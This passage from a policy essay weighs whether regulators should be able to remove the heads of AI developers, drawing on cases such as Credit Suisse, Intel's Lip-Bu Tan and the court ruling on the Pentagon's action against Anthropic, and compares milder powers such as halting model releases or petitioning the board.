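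However, even experienced regulators struggle with this kind of judgement. In the year to September 2020, the Prudential Regulation Authority received 1,360 applications to approve senior managers, and firms withdrew 98. The authority interviewed about 5% of candidates and, by the time of its evaluation, had never formally rejected anyone. This does not prove that the test has no effect, because firms may withdraw weak candidates once supervisors express doubts. But outsiders cannot tell from the published record what standard the authority applies.

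AI makes the judgement harder. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, British MPs have asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to explain by the end of 2026 what it expects of senior managers when a financial firm's use of AI causes harm. The FCA has a decade's experience of personal accountability and still needs to explain this for banks, so a new regulator would find it harder to set a standard for the people who build the models.

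Regulators may also hesitate to use a power they have. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the Swiss regulator, FINMA, raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. An official deciding whether to remove the head of a trillion-dollar AI developer would have similar reasons to wait.

As a partial answer, Rosenbacke and colleagues would have reviewers judge how someone made a decision rather than how it turned out. Reviewers would ask whether the person disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered the warning in writing, and whether the critic escaped punishment. An official could answer these questions without knowing how to make a model safe. *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026) takes a related approach, comparing AI developers' unverified claims with the accounting failures that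 led Congress to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. That law requires chief executives to certify their companies' accounts, and an official can often prove that a certificate was false without being able to run the company.

Jes Staley's case suggests that a regulator can judge honesty more easily than competence. A chief executive who disclosed everything but made bad decisions would probably pass a test of honesty, and only the board could act.

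### Would officials use the power fairly?

A recent case suggests how American officials might behave if they could remove the heads of technology companies. On 7 August 2025 President Trump demanded on social media that Lip-Bu Tan, chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, resign immediately, saying he had conflicts of interest. A senator had raised questions about Tan's investments in Chinese technology companies. Trump had no legal power to remove him. Tan visited the White House a few days later, and Trump then praised him. Tan kept his job, and before the end of the month Intel had agreed to let the government take a stake of about 10%.

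The worry about Tan's investments may have been genuine, and nobody has shown that Trump dropped the demand in exchange for the stake. But he named no rule that Tan had broken and withdrew the demand without an inquiry. If he had had the power to remove Tan, Intel would have had even more reason to offer him something.

The other case led to a court judgment. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company and Dario Amodei of "duplicity" and said he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label Congress had created to protect military systems from sabotage by adversaries. He also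 told military contractors to stop all business with the company.

Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that this was unlawful retaliation for criticism. According to her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the government's whole rationale was a four-page memo written after two of the three actions at issue. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other AI models, and relied instead on the claim that it could not trust a company that had criticised it in the press. Two days after the memo, its author, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about their contract talks: "I think we are very close here."

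The judge also found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted. She made her earlier temporary order permanent and refused the government even a short delay, according to the law firm Jones Walker. A separate case about a designation under another law was still before the appeals court in Washington in early September.

A fit and proper test could have made the government's position easier to defend. Hegseth had already publicly accused Amodei of duplicity, and officials with a general power to judge fitness could have opened a case against Amodei personally. A loss of "trust" would then have sounded more like a legal ground.

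Supporters of a removal power can reply that the courts checked the government, since Judge Lin first blocked its actions on 26 March, four weeks after they began. But a company can win back a customer after four weeks more easily than a chief executive can win back a post that someone else now holds. The law on supply chain risks also had safeguards, which helped the judge undo the decision but did not prevent it. The law required Hegseth to find in writing that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but nothing in the record showed which alternatives he had considered.

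Both cases come from one administration, and an independent agency might have behaved better. But Trump's dismissal of about 17 inspectors general in 2025 suggests that a president may replace the officials who hold the power to remove a developer's leaders, and laws usually stay in force after the government that passed them leaves office.

The assumption that a regulator would use its power fairly therefore looks too weak to support a broad power to judge leaders' fitness. It is more plausible if the regulator can remove leaders only for a short list of acts, such as knowingly giving officials a false test result, and only after a judge agrees.

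### Milder powers

Suppose Larch's chief executive has hidden a failed safety test from her board and from officials. The table compares what a regulator could do about it under direct removal and under four alternatives.

| Power | Effect on the hidden test | How officials could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct removal | She loses her post | Punish a critic |
| Halting a release | The model stops and she stays | Delay a disfavoured company's product |
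| Notice of senior appointments and departures | The regulator learns whom to question | Put informal pressure on the board |
| Approval before appointment | None, if she already holds the post | Leave an application unanswered |
| A request to the board that a court can review | Directors must answer the evidence | Publicise a weak accusation |

Lawmakers and developers have focused mainly on halting releases. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would let a cabinet secretary issue emergency orders restricting a model. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Wilfully violating an order would be a crime. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from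 the policy group ARI, also combines an emergency power with prompt court review. Amodei has proposed letting the government block or reverse releases of unsafe models, as it can with aircraft, according to Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief*.

Officials can also misuse a power over models, but the damage is easier to reverse. On 12 June 2026 the government told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic disputed the basis for the directive and disabled both models for every customer. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. The disruption was severe for a measure aimed at some users, but one of the models was back on general sale within three weeks, whereas a removed chief executive might not have returned within a year.

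Officials with the power to halt a model can stop only what they know about. If Larch's chief executive hid a test from them, they would have reason to doubt her later reports, and halting one model would leave her in charge of the next.

Requiring a developer to report changes in its senior posts, as American airlines must for their directors of safety, would impose little burden and leave the company free to choose who holds them. The requirement would add almost nothing for the chief executive of a listed company, because investors already learn of the departure within days.

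Requiring approval before appointment gives officials their best chance to question a candidate while the company can still choose someone else. It would not cover founders already in their posts unless the law required them to apply too. It is also the easiest of these powers to abuse quietly, because an official who dislikes a candidate can delay the decision. The British regulator has heard concerns that firms might choose people who resemble their existing executives.

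In the case of the hidden test, the regulator would do better to go to the board first. It would send Larch's directors the test log and the false report, say which listed act the chief executive appears to have committed, and give them perhaps ten days to suspend her, dismiss her or explain in writing why not. If they refused, the regulator could ask a judge to take away her authority over releases until the facts were clear, and would have to prove its case. The directors would know the company better than the regulator's officials do, and the judge would be less exposed to political pressure. Meanwhile, an order halting the release would deal with any urgent danger.

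The main risk is that directors would grant every request to keep the regulator happy, so an official could in effect dismiss a chief executive without any review by a judge. Intel's experience shows how much influence even an informal demand can have. The chief executive should therefore be able to challenge the request itself in court before the ten days run out, and the regulator should have to publish its reasons once the directors have decided.

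A regulator's request that the board remove the chief executive would also achieve little where the chief executive controls the votes, because he or she could vote out the directors who agreed to it. The judge's order would then have to cover the chief executive's voting shares as well as the post, as the SEC's settlement with Elizabeth Holmes did by requiring her to give up voting control of Theranos.
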